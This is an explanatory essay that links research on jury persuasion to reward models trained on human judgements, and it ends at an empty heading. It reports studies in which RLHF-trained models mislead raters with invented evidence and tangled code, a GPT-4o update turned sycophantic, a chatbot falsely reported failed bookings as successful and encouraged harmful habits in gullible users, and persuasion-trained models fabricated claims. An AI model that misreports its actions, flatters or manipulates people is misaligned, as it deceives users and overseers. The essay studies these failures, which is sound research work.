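# What research on persuading juries teaches about reward models trained on human judgements

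## How reward models learn from raters and what mock trials measure

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which AI answers people will prefer. Developers train it on the judgements of raters, people they pay or ask to compare answers, and then use its predictions as scores to train another model, usually the language model behind a chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). With RLHF, developers don't have to write down what makes an answer good, which nobody knows how to do in full. But the scores also reflect whatever swayed the raters. A rater who can't check an answer may judge it by its length or confident tone. Such features are called cues because they sway judgement without being evidence of correctness.

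Courts have faced a similar difficulty for much longer. Jurors have to weigh claims they cannot check, made by professionals whose job is to convince them. Psychologists have spent decades measuring what influences jurors when the evidence stays the same. Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, date the start of systematic work to 1953, when the University of Chicago launched its Jury Project. They counted 206 studies of deliberating juries published between 1955 and 1999, leaving out the larger literature on individual jurors because it was nearly impossible to review in full. How far these findings apply to raters depends on what raters do and on what the jury experiments measured.

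### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is trained on pairwise comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better answer. Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook current to 2026, that developers collect choices instead of asking raters to write ideal answers because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, the rater held a conversation with the model and marked preferences on an eight-point scale from strongly preferring answer A to strongly preferring answer B. The scale had no midpoint, so raters could not record a tie. For training, the developers used only which answer the rater preferred, not how strongly. Chatbot companies also collect judgements from ordinary users by showing them two answers side by side or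 offering a thumbs up and a thumbs down.

A chosen answer is only better than the one beside it. As Lambert points out, both may be wrong.

Developers then fit a model to the choices. In the design that Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, call discriminative, a language model receives an extra output layer that returns a single number, the score r, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects two scores to a choice:

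P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ converts any difference between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to both scores leaves the probability the same.

At first the scores are arbitrary. For each comparison in the data, the training program computes a loss,

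loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

and adjusts the model's internal weights to make the average loss smaller. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the answer that the rater chose leads by two points, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. The largest corrections therefore come from comparisons that the current scores get badly wrong. After many thousands of them the reward model can score answers that no rater has ever seen.

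That ability is what the next stage of training exploits. The language model generates answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, so that the quantity to maximise is

average score − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

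KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and β sets how strongly drift is penalised. Some methods do without a separate reward model. Zhong and colleagues describe direct preference optimisation, in which the score is implicit in the probabilities that the language model assigns to answers. The raters' choices are still the training signal, so whatever biased them affects the language model directly rather than through a reward model.

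### Where human comparisons still enter

By 2026, machines were doing some of the raters' work. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a September paper on errors in reward signals, lists RLHF with two other ways of producing rewards. One uses automatic checks, mostly in mathematics and programming, where software can compare the output with a known solution. The other uses rubrics, which are lists of separate criteria. An AI judge scores an answer on each criterion, and a program combines the scores into one number. Lambert gives an example of a preference that needs no rater. A prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter g. Developers generate one poem with that constraint in the prompt and one without it, and label the first as preferred.

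AI feedback can also replace human raters. Bai and colleagues, who introduced the technique in 2022, took their harmlessness labels from a language model and their helpfulness labels from people, according to Zhong and colleagues. Lambert writes that nobody outside the companies that build the latest models knows their exact balance of human and AI preference data, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. He reports that professional workforces generate the human data for the most popular models. A small contract costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and buyers expect to discard much of the early ones. Many newcomers skip human data because of the trouble and expense.

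Automatic checks now handle the questions that least needed a rater. The remaining questions involve advice, explanation and open-ended writing, where no program can settle which answer is better and raters also have the least to go on. Using an AI judge doesn't remove this difficulty, because a judge that agrees closely with people may well agree with them about tone, though Zhong and colleagues cite the close agreement between AI and human judgements as a point in favour of AI feedback. Rubrics also have human origins. *C2* (April 2026), a paper on reward models that use rubrics, notes that most such methods rely on rubrics from human annotators or proprietary models and largely assume that the rubrics are correct.

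Developers already know some of the cues that influence raters. Lambert lists prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer disproportionately affects the choice, and preferences for longer answers, certain formatting and flattery. He considers the length and formatting preferences easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy, which is agreeing with users at the expense of truth. Labelling instructions seldom mention sycophancy because it arises from the raters' own reactions.

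### Tone against correctness, in numbers

A calculation shows how a cue passes from raters into a trained model. Suppose one group of raters chooses as if correctness added 1.0 to an answer's score and a confident tone added another 0.5. Suppose a second group can barely check the answers because they lack time or expertise, so correctness adds only 0.2 for them, while tone still adds 0.5.

| Answer | Score from raters who can check | Score from raters who barely can |
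|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Right and hedged | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong and confident | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wrong and hedged | 0.0 | 0.0 |

When raters who can check compare the confident wrong answer with the hedged right one, the difference is 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. The wrong answer wins σ(−0.5), or 38%, of the time, so the reward model still ranks the two correctly. With raters who can barely check, the difference is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, and the wrong answer wins 57% of the time, so the reward model ranks it higher. More raters of the same kind would make the 57% estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the ranking.

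Optimisation favours a confident tone even when raters can check the answers, because tone is easier to change than accuracy. Suppose a model answers 60% of questions correctly and hedges throughout. Raising its accuracy to 70% requires better knowledge or reasoning, and adds 0.1 to its average score if the raters can check and 0.02 if they cannot. Switching every answer to a confident tone adds 0.5 in both cases and requires no extra knowledge. This first damages calibration, the match between how confident a source is and how often it is right.

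Training can also turn a mild preference into a near-uniform habit. For the objective given above, the best possible trained model has odds between two answers equal to its starting odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). If the starting model gives the confident wrong answer and the hedged right one equally often, and β is 0.1, a lead of 0.3 for the wrong answer multiplies its odds by e³, or about 20. The trained model then gives the wrong answer in 95% of the cases where it gives one of the two, although raters favoured it by only 57 to 43. With raters who can check, the same calculation puts that answer's share below 1%, so the result depends heavily on whether the difference is above or below zero. Real training stops short of this optimum, and only experiments on trained models can show how close it comes. Treating scores as sums is still useful, and statistical corrections that add cue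 terms to the Bradley–Terry formula build on it.

### The mock-trial experiment

To measure how much correctness and tone each affect a person's judgement, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other fixed. Jury researchers do this with mock trials, partly because they can rarely observe real deliberations. In 1955 members of the Chicago project audiotaped several real deliberations in a federal court, and the protests that followed led the federal government and most states to ban access to the jury room. Of the 206 studies that Devine and colleagues gathered, 136 used mock juries. Most of the others analysed court records, and only 13 were field studies or experiments with real juries.

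Mock jurors read, hear or watch a simulated trial. The experimenter prepares two or more versions of the case that differ in a single respect, such as how sure a witness sounds, and randomly assigns each participant to one version. Participants decide on guilt or liability, estimate the probability of guilt or, in a civil case, award damages. Because assignment is random, any difference in verdicts or awards beyond sampling error must come from the feature that varied.

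Mock trials can isolate the effect of a very small difference. *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations* (Bornstein, 1999) describes an experiment by Halverson and colleagues that used an audiotaped drink-driving trial. Judges read out the same instructions whether or not they believed the defendant was guilty, so only their manner of speaking could differ. Among mock jurors from the community, the judge's private belief influenced verdicts when the instructions had the standard wording, but not when the wording was clearer. A companion experiment, in which nearly all the participants were students, showed no effect. Bornstein warns against making much of the contrast because the community experiment had only 10 to 14 people in each condition, and samples this small are a common weakness of mock trials.

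### Students, transcripts and hypothetical defendants

Critics have doubted from the beginning that such experiments tell us about juries, most often because of who takes part and what they see. Bornstein reviewed the first twenty years of *Law and Human Behavior*, the leading American journal in the field, and found 113 jury simulations. Students played the jurors in 65% of them, and that share was rising. Of the 113, 55% presented the trial in writing and two used live actors.

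Bornstein then collected the studies that had tested whether any of this matters. Of 26 that compared students with other adults, five found a difference in verdicts, mostly because the students were more lenient. Of 11 that compared ways of presenting the trial, three found a difference, but not in the same direction. For the study of persuasion, the average verdict matters less than whether a cue affects both groups equally, and Bornstein found a cue that didn't in only two of the 26 studies. In one of them, by Cutler and colleagues, experienced jurors paid more attention than students to whether the culprit had carried a weapon and whether the witness had searched through mugshots. Eight other features of the eyewitness evidence, including the witness's expressed confidence, affected both groups alike.

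That is somewhat reassuring, but a small study that finds no difference between the groups is weak evidence that they are the same, because detecting a difference between two effects takes a far larger sample than detecting the effects themselves. Also, nobody had varied the sample and the medium within one experiment. Later counter-examples include McCabe, Krauss and Lieberman (2010), who found that a community sample was more punitive than students and also more persuaded by an expert's clinical testimony. More recently, researchers have begun recruiting participants online. *Law and Psychology Grows Up, Goes Online, and Replicates* (Irvine, Hoffman and Wilkinson-Ryan) reports that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, respond much like participants in person but pay closer attention.

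Most mock jurors also decide alone. *Mock Jurors' Determinations of Guilt in Sexual Offences Involving Male Victims*, a systematic review from 2025, found no study in its field that required participants to deliberate. The practice is defensible because individual verdicts usually predict the group's. In the 225 trials whose jurors the Chicago researchers interviewed, the majority on the first ballot prevailed more than 90% of the time. *Admissibility of Prior Sexual History Evidence*, a 2025 experiment with student mock jurors, cites research in which at most 15% of jurors changed their minds during deliberation. Individual verdicts are least predictive in close cases, where a few jurors who change their minds can decide the outcome.

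The absence of real stakes is harder to fix, because a simulation can't send anyone to prison. The US Supreme Court dismissed several jury simulations in a capital case in 1986, partly because the participants were not sworn jurors deciding an actual defendant's fate. Bornstein and McCabe (2005), in *Jurors of the Absurd?*, found only five studies that directly tested whether real stakes matter. In Diamond and Zeisel's study, real juries and two kinds of experimental jury sat through the same ten criminal trials in Illinois, and the experimental juries tended to convict more often. Wilson and Donnerstein found the opposite when students judged a fellow student accused of stealing an exam, with those who believed the hearing was real convicting more often. Kerr and colleagues found no difference, and in the remaining two studies the effect depended on other features of the case. In Wilson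 and Donnerstein's experiment, participants who thought the case was real also remembered more of the evidence. People who remember less of the evidence have more reason to rely on cues, so simulations may overstate how much cues affect real jurors.

*Mock Juries, Real Trials* (Ross, 2024) recounts a British dispute in which two research methods gave conflicting results. Surveys of real jurors after their trials found that hardly any believed common myths about rape, while a review of mock-jury studies found overwhelming evidence that jurors do. Of the 28 studies in that review that examined whether belief in such myths was linked to reluctance to convict, 25 suggested a link, but only two included deliberation. Surveys are limited too, because jurors may misremember or give the answer that sounds respectable. Ross proposes seating shadow juries in real courtrooms, where they would hear the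 whole case and deliberate without deciding the outcome. Researchers in Oxford did this for thirty trials half a century ago, and others have since done it in Illinois and Korea.

Much of this criticism loses its force when mock trials are used to study raters instead of jurors. Raters mostly read text on a screen, judge it alone and send nobody to prison, so a student reading a ten-page transcript is a rather good stand-in for them, though a poor one for a juror. *Jury Decision Making*, a later review with the same title as the one by Devine and colleagues, gives another reason to expect the findings to transfer. It argues that juries generally weigh evidence well and that their errors follow psychological principles that hold for people in general. The direction of an effect should carry over, but its size depends on the case, the wording and the pool of participants, so no mock trial can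 supply a number to replace the 0.5 for tone.

### Sensitivity and scepticism

Many courtroom safeguards are meant to make jurors harder to fool, but counting how often jurors believe a witness cannot show whether one has worked. If they believe the witness less often, they may have become better at telling strong evidence from weak (sensitivity), or they may believe everything less (scepticism).

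Suppose raters accept 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, and that after a warning about misleading answers they accept 66% and 33%. They now let through fewer wrong answers, which looks like progress, but they also reject many more right ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate the ability to discriminate from the readiness to say yes, measures the ability with

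d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve. Before the warning d′ is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. After it, d′ is 0.41 − (−0.44) = 0.85. The raters tell right from wrong no better than before, and the warning has produced scepticism. Had their acceptance of wrong answers fallen to 30% while that of right answers stayed at 80%, d′ would have risen to about 1.37, a real gain in sensitivity.

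The distinction matters even more for reward models than for courts. A more sceptical jury acquits more often, but a rater comparing two answers has to choose one, so doubt that lowers both scores by the same amount cancels out of r_A − r_B. Under the theory's standard assumption of two normal curves with equal spread, a rater who sees a right and a wrong answer together picks the right one with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 72% before the warning, 73% after the sceptical shift and 83% after the gain in sensitivity.

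Distrust of a particular cue has a different effect, because it can lower the rating of one answer in a pair without lowering the other's. If a warning removed the whole 0.5 weight that raters give to confident tone, the confident wrong answer in the earlier example would beat the hedged right one 45% of the time instead of 57%. It would still win that often because raters would still give correctness a weight of only 0.2.

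A mock trial can measure sensitivity to evidence only if the experimenter varies the strength of the evidence as well as its presentation. Kaplan and Krupa did so in one of the five studies of real and hypothetical stakes, and their participants convicted more often when the evidence was strong. An experiment that keeps the strength of the evidence constant can show that a cue influences people, but not whether a remedy improves their judgement or only makes them more suspicious.

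### Juror and rater compared

Raters resemble mock jurors in what they see and in the low stakes of each decision. Their working conditions differ from real jurors' in several ways that affect how far courtroom findings and remedies apply to them.

| | Juror | Rater |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes | A defendant's liberty or a litigant's money | Pay, and a small influence on a future model |
| Time | Days or weeks on one case | Usually minutes on one comparison |
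| Repetition | One trial, occasionally a few | Many comparisons, week after week |
| Opponent | A lawyer who contests the other side's case | A second answer, which normally does not criticise the first |
| Known correct answers | Almost never | Available for some tasks, such as mathematics |
| Persuader that adapts | A lawyer, who sees each jury once | A model that developers retrain on raters' choices over many rounds |

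Some of the differences between raters and jurors make raters' accuracy easier to measure and improve. Courts rarely find out whether a verdict was true, so the Chicago researchers had to compare juries with the trial judges instead. The two agreed in 78% of 3,500 trials, but we can't tell from this who was right in the rest. A developer can include questions with known answers in a rater's queue and compute d′ directly. Raters also repeat the task, so they can learn from feedback on earlier batches, whereas jurors go home after the trial.

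The last row of the table has no close parallel in court. Lawyers do adapt, and Ross mentions American consultancies that sell shadow juries to wealthy clients who want to find out beforehand which arguments work, but this amounts to a few rehearsals before a single trial. In RLHF, raters' choices in each round shape the model that writes the next round's answers. Developers prefer to collect new comparisons of those answers because comparisons of another model's output are less effective for training. Meta collected such data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Mock-trial experiments measure the effect of a cue that a researcher chose once and held fixed, so they don't estimate what happens when the persuader keeps adjusting to the people who judge it.

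## Whether training on human approval teaches models to persuade

The earlier calculation, in which a mild preference for a confident tone became a near-uniform habit, used invented weights. To test whether anything like this happens, researchers have to train a model on human approval, show people its answers from before and after the training, and compare what people accept with what is correct. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to do this systematically. Its results are still the most direct evidence on the question, but a later team found serious faults in the code.

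### An experiment with known answers

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks on which they could count the raters' mistakes. QuALITY is a set of reading questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (word fragments). The model had to choose between the right answer and the most tempting wrong one, and argue for its choice in writing. APPS is a set of programming problems. Each problem has an average of 34 unit tests (small automatic checks), and a program counts as correct if it passes all of them.

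For the reading questions, the team trained one reward model on people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY passages and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a prompt and pick the better of two models' answers. They had too few human judgements to do the same for programming. Because raters in a pilot study had checked each program with two or three simple tests of their own, the team instead rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in APPS. This crude reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as raters correlated with each other (0.63).

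The judges were better qualified than many raters. For the reading task, the team hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, after a trial round that excluded people who simply agreed with the model. They could see the passage and had three minutes per question. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the code. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Judges earned more for correct verdicts. None of them knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

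| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the reward model built for the task, raters were wrong more often than chance. They used their full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become lazier. Between 71% and 90% of raters got worse, depending on the setting, so the result wasn't driven by a few gullible people.

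Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for true correctness and showed raters answers to 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the share of wrong answers that raters accepted grew much less than under the approval-based rewards. On the reading task, the explanations were generally unconvincing because nothing in the reward favoured convincing ones, and many raters chose "unsure". The effect therefore depends on what the reward measures, not on reinforcement learning alone.

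The raters' comments suggest some of what the models had learned. Even before RLHF, the reading model invented evidence, but the inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Afterwards it produced quotations and statistics that looked authoritative. The untrained model might start by defending answer A and finish by defending B, whereas the trained one argued consistently for a single answer. The trained programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Raters who could not follow the code wrote tests instead, and the programs passed them. One such program passed only 26.8% of the official tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but raters found its error because the code was clearly laid out.

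### What a second team found in the code

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had set out to build on this experiment. When they re-ran the reading task, they found that the trained model gave the same letter (A or B) about 98% of the time. Before this training, the model already chose B 88.5% of the time.

They traced the habit to a setting that cut each story off after fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average passage. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions of each story, and it judged that the shortened one no longer settled the question for about 86–88% of the questions. During training, the reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story. So the model usually could not work out the right answer, and the reward model could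 not tell whether an answer was right. In terms of the earlier calculation, correctness added nothing to the score, which depended only on how the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then fixed the setup. They gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the new model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original run it had stayed at around 50%.

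This re-run covered only the simulated part of one setting, the reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward model, and no human raters saw the new answers. In one check, the team kept the new model but restored the old cuts to the text. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Chandna and colleagues count that as the disappearance of reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in a reward. But Wen and colleagues had claimed that approval rises while correctness barely moves, and a model whose score climbs at near-chance accuracy would fit that description. The check is also hard to reconcile with the re-analysis's statement that missing text entirely explains the original pattern, because text was missing here too and accuracy did not fall. The change of model or the new prompt must have contributed. Each run occupied eight high-end processors for about three days,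 and the team lacked the resources for the run that would have separated the two.

The cuts were milder in programming, where they removed part of roughly a third of the problem descriptions. A 384-token limit on the model's output may have encouraged the dense code that raters found hard to read.

The original team replied that the restrictions were part of the design. They argued that raters with little time cannot check a long article, and that the judges in earlier debate experiments had not read the whole story either. They added that developers with modest budgets still cut texts short. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper mentions none of this, and that the earlier judges had other help in checking an argument.

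The reply is reasonable for the reward model but weak for the model in training. Raters often can't verify an answer, and a reward model trained on their choices won't be able to either. But no developer would want to train a model to answer questions about a document it can't read. When the right answer is out of reach, the model can raise its score only by sounding right, so the experiment can't show how often RLHF misleads people when correct answers would also raise the score. The effects in the table are probably larger than ordinary training would produce. The human measurements are still valid. Raters who had the passage and were paid to be right accepted more wrong answers after the training than before, and nobody has repeated that part of the experiment with the faults removed.

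### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case outside the laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind OpenAI's widely used chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

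OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the company believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

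Automatic evaluations of the update looked good, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they worried more about tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI did not require releases to pass a sycophancy test. The company gave the good results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the update. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such problems with behaviour as a reason to block a release.

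The user trial was a poor safeguard because it partly measured the same thing as the new reward. Its results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users who reward flattery during training will also reward it in a trial. Similarly, a court would learn little about a lawyer's honesty by asking jurors he had just won over.

The episode is limited evidence about causes, because OpenAI changed the model's memory features and its data in the same update, described its explanation as an early assessment, and published no comparison with the thumbs signal switched off.

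### Users' ratings and raters' judgements

The GPT-4o episode involved users, so it is not proof about paid raters. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in practice, and doubt only that the same has been established for paid raters. Users and raters differ in what they know and what they want. A rater compares two answers to somebody else's question, under written instructions, and an employer can check the work. A user wrote the question and may be hoping for a particular reply, much like a party to a court case, who would not be allowed on the jury. Users also usually rate a single answer with nothing to compare it to.

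Chatbot Arena falls in between, because its visitors compare two answers, as raters do, but write the prompts themselves, as users do. One reward model in Wen and colleagues' experiment therefore learned from users, although hired raters did the final judging.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest why it should matter whether raters wrote the prompts themselves. People tend to favour answers that match their own beliefs. If a prompt contains a mistake, whoever wrote it probably shares the mistake, while an independent rater may not. They conjecture that models trained on ratings by prompt writers become more sycophantic than models trained on independent ratings. They did not test this, but a developer could do so cheaply by having both groups judge the same pairs of answers.

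User feedback can also reward deception and manipulation, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small chatbot over several rounds on thumbs up or down ratings from language models playing the users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user could not see. Honest reports of the error earned poor ratings, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

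In another setting, users talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of them gullible, meaning they would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from details in their background and encouraged them, while giving everybody else sensible advice. The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Since the team designed the gullible users, the experiment doesn't measure how common such people are. But it shows that an average over all users, which is what a trial like OpenAI's reports, can hide the damage almost completely. Paid raters who judge a random sample of conversations would also rarely see it.

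### Training for persuasion itself

In all these cases persuasion was a side effect of seeking approval. Other researchers have rewarded persuasion directly, which makes it easier to see what training selects when the goal is to change people's minds. The largest such study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), reported three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a percentage scale, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

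The team tried two kinds of training. In one, they fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the opening experiment to imitate what had worked. In the other, they trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each reply would move the participant's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

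Imitation added 0.26 points to the persuasive effect of two open models, which is indistinguishable from zero. The reward model added 2.32 points. It raised a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the reward model's choice to matter much.

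But the reward model lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points, whereas imitation raised it by 4.89. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower, a much bigger drop than the reward model caused. Hackenburg and colleagues could not see how OpenAI had trained either version, so this comparison shows that a commercial model can become more persuasive and less accurate at the same time, but not why.

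They attribute this to the information the models supplied. Of the eight prompting strategies they tested, telling the model to offer facts and evidence worked best, 27% better than simply telling it to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction, and tailoring the message to the person added less than one point. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. But the models ran short of true claims, and when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%.

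Making false claims didn't seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make information up, it made more false claims but persuaded no better. The inaccuracy looks like a by-product of making so many claims, at least with listeners who chat for nine minutes and seldom look anything up.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (October 2026) reports experiments with human participants that complicate both findings. The two methods ranked in the opposite order. Fine-tuning on persuasive text increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, and a further stage of preference optimisation added nothing. Each comparison involved roughly 320 to 350 people, and the researchers had not registered their plan in advance, so the much larger British study deserves more weight. Still, preference training evidently doesn't make every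 model more persuasive.

Fabrication can help a model persuade when the model is trained harder and the listener is more resistant. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models rewarded only for shifting a simulated listener's belief. With a stubborn listener, one small model's shift rose from 0.37 to 0.86. On a test set named after the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The models also grew more coercive and began to urge listeners outright to update their beliefs. Models trained with a neutral listener invented claims less often. These findings contradict the British result less than they seem to, because Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to lie and measured people's reactions. Here, the models could try many lies, and training reinforced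 those that worked on one particular kind of listener.

### Which tactics training finds

The most common tactic in these experiments is giving the appearance of evidence. Wen and colleagues' reading models produced better fake quotations, the political chatbots produced more claims, and the models facing a stubborn listener invented facts. Fake citations may be another example. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) used 900 questions to compare language models before and after the later stages of training, and found that fabrication rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. A simple preference model given only surface features of the citations favoured the later models' answers 86% of the time, because they cited more. However, Naboulsi did not vary the reward, and notes that models could produce the same pattern simply by obeying a request for sources. His prediction that fabrication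 would rise most where the incentive to fabricate was greatest also failed.

Training can only strengthen what a model already does now and then. Shapira and colleagues derive this exactly for agreement with a user's false belief. Let p be the share of agreeing answers before training. In the notation used earlier for the best possible trained model,

change in p = p(1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / M_all,

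where each M is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, the correcting answers or all answers. If agreeing answers score 0.1 higher than correcting ones and β is 0.1, a model that agreed 20% of the time will agree about 40% of the time. One that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 2.7%. Repetition changes the picture, though. If developers train five times, each time starting from the previous result, and the lead of 0.1 persists, the same 1% grows to 60%.

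Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement above correction. They added a user's mistaken view to factual questions and had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scored of many answers made sycophancy more frequent on those prompts and less frequent on the rest. Whether training with a reward model makes a model more sycophantic can therefore depend on the question.

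The two cases differ largely in whether correct answers score better than answers that only look correct. With the full story available, accuracy in the repaired reading experiment rose by 23 points. With most of the story missing, accuracy hardly moved, and training in the original experiment changed the models' arguments instead. Persuasive tactics should therefore be common where raters can't check the answer and the model can't easily find the right one, as with questions at the edge of its knowledge or reports on actions that nobody else observed.

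Raters are unlikely to notice when this happens. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. In a separate test on reward models, Wu had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels before the reward signal fell by half, while the accuracy figure that developers usually check barely changed. All three of Wen and colleagues' models had improved when judged by approval alone, and the researchers could see the problem only because they knew the right answers.

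## How anchors move numerical judgements

A number can influence a judgement even when no one gives an argument for it. In a civil trial, the plaintiff's lawyer often names a sum, and jurors who hear a larger sum tend to award more on the same evidence. Psychologists call such a number an anchor because it pulls later judgements towards it. Raters encounter anchors when an AI system suggests a label for them to approve, or when an answer states an estimate they can't check. How much anchors affect a reward model depends on whether raters score answers one at a time or compare them, and on how the anchor changes their thinking.

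### Belief or the use of a scale

In the standard experiment, participants say whether a quantity is larger or smaller than some number, and then estimate it. People asked whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than 800 metres give higher estimates, on average, than people asked about 100 metres, but psychologists disagree about why.

According to Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 insufficient-adjustment account, people start at the anchor, move towards a plausible value and stop too early. The selective-accessibility account attributes the effect to memory. To judge whether the tower could be 800 metres tall, people recall facts that would fit that height, and those facts are still on their minds when they make their own estimate. Under the scale-distortion account, which Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012, the anchor doesn't change what people believe about the tower. After thinking about 800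 metres, 300 metres seems small to them, so they give a larger number for the same imagined height. Similarly, estimating a raccoon's weight influences the next estimate of a giraffe's weight, but estimating a tricycle's weight does not.

The difference matters because jurors can compare two injuries without using a scale. If a high demand only makes jurors use larger numbers, they would still know which of two plaintiffs had suffered more, and a court could help them by explaining what the numbers mean. If the demand convinces them that an injury is worse than it is, they may also rank the plaintiffs wrongly, and explaining the scale won't help.

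In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, Bahník (2021) had 512 people compare the sizes of 13 objects with random numbers from a simulated slot machine before estimating any of the sizes. Twelve other questions in metres came between each comparison and its estimate, so any distortion of the scale should have worn off. Estimates were still about 234 metres higher for the largest anchor (1,000) than for the smallest (1). This weakens the theory that anchors work by distorting the scale, but doesn't refute it, because participants might have remembered the anchors.

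If people stop adjusting too early, as the adjustment account holds, hurrying them should leave them closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, found no such effect in four experiments with 898 people. In one, a time limit cut the average response from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds, but the anchors had about as much effect as without the limit. Röseler and colleagues also think other researchers' experiments refute selective accessibility. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, which tested 1,968 people under a plan fixed in advance, still found a pattern closer to adjustment than to selective accessibility. No account fits all of these results, so whether an anchor changes belief needs checking for each kind of judgement.

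### The size of the effect

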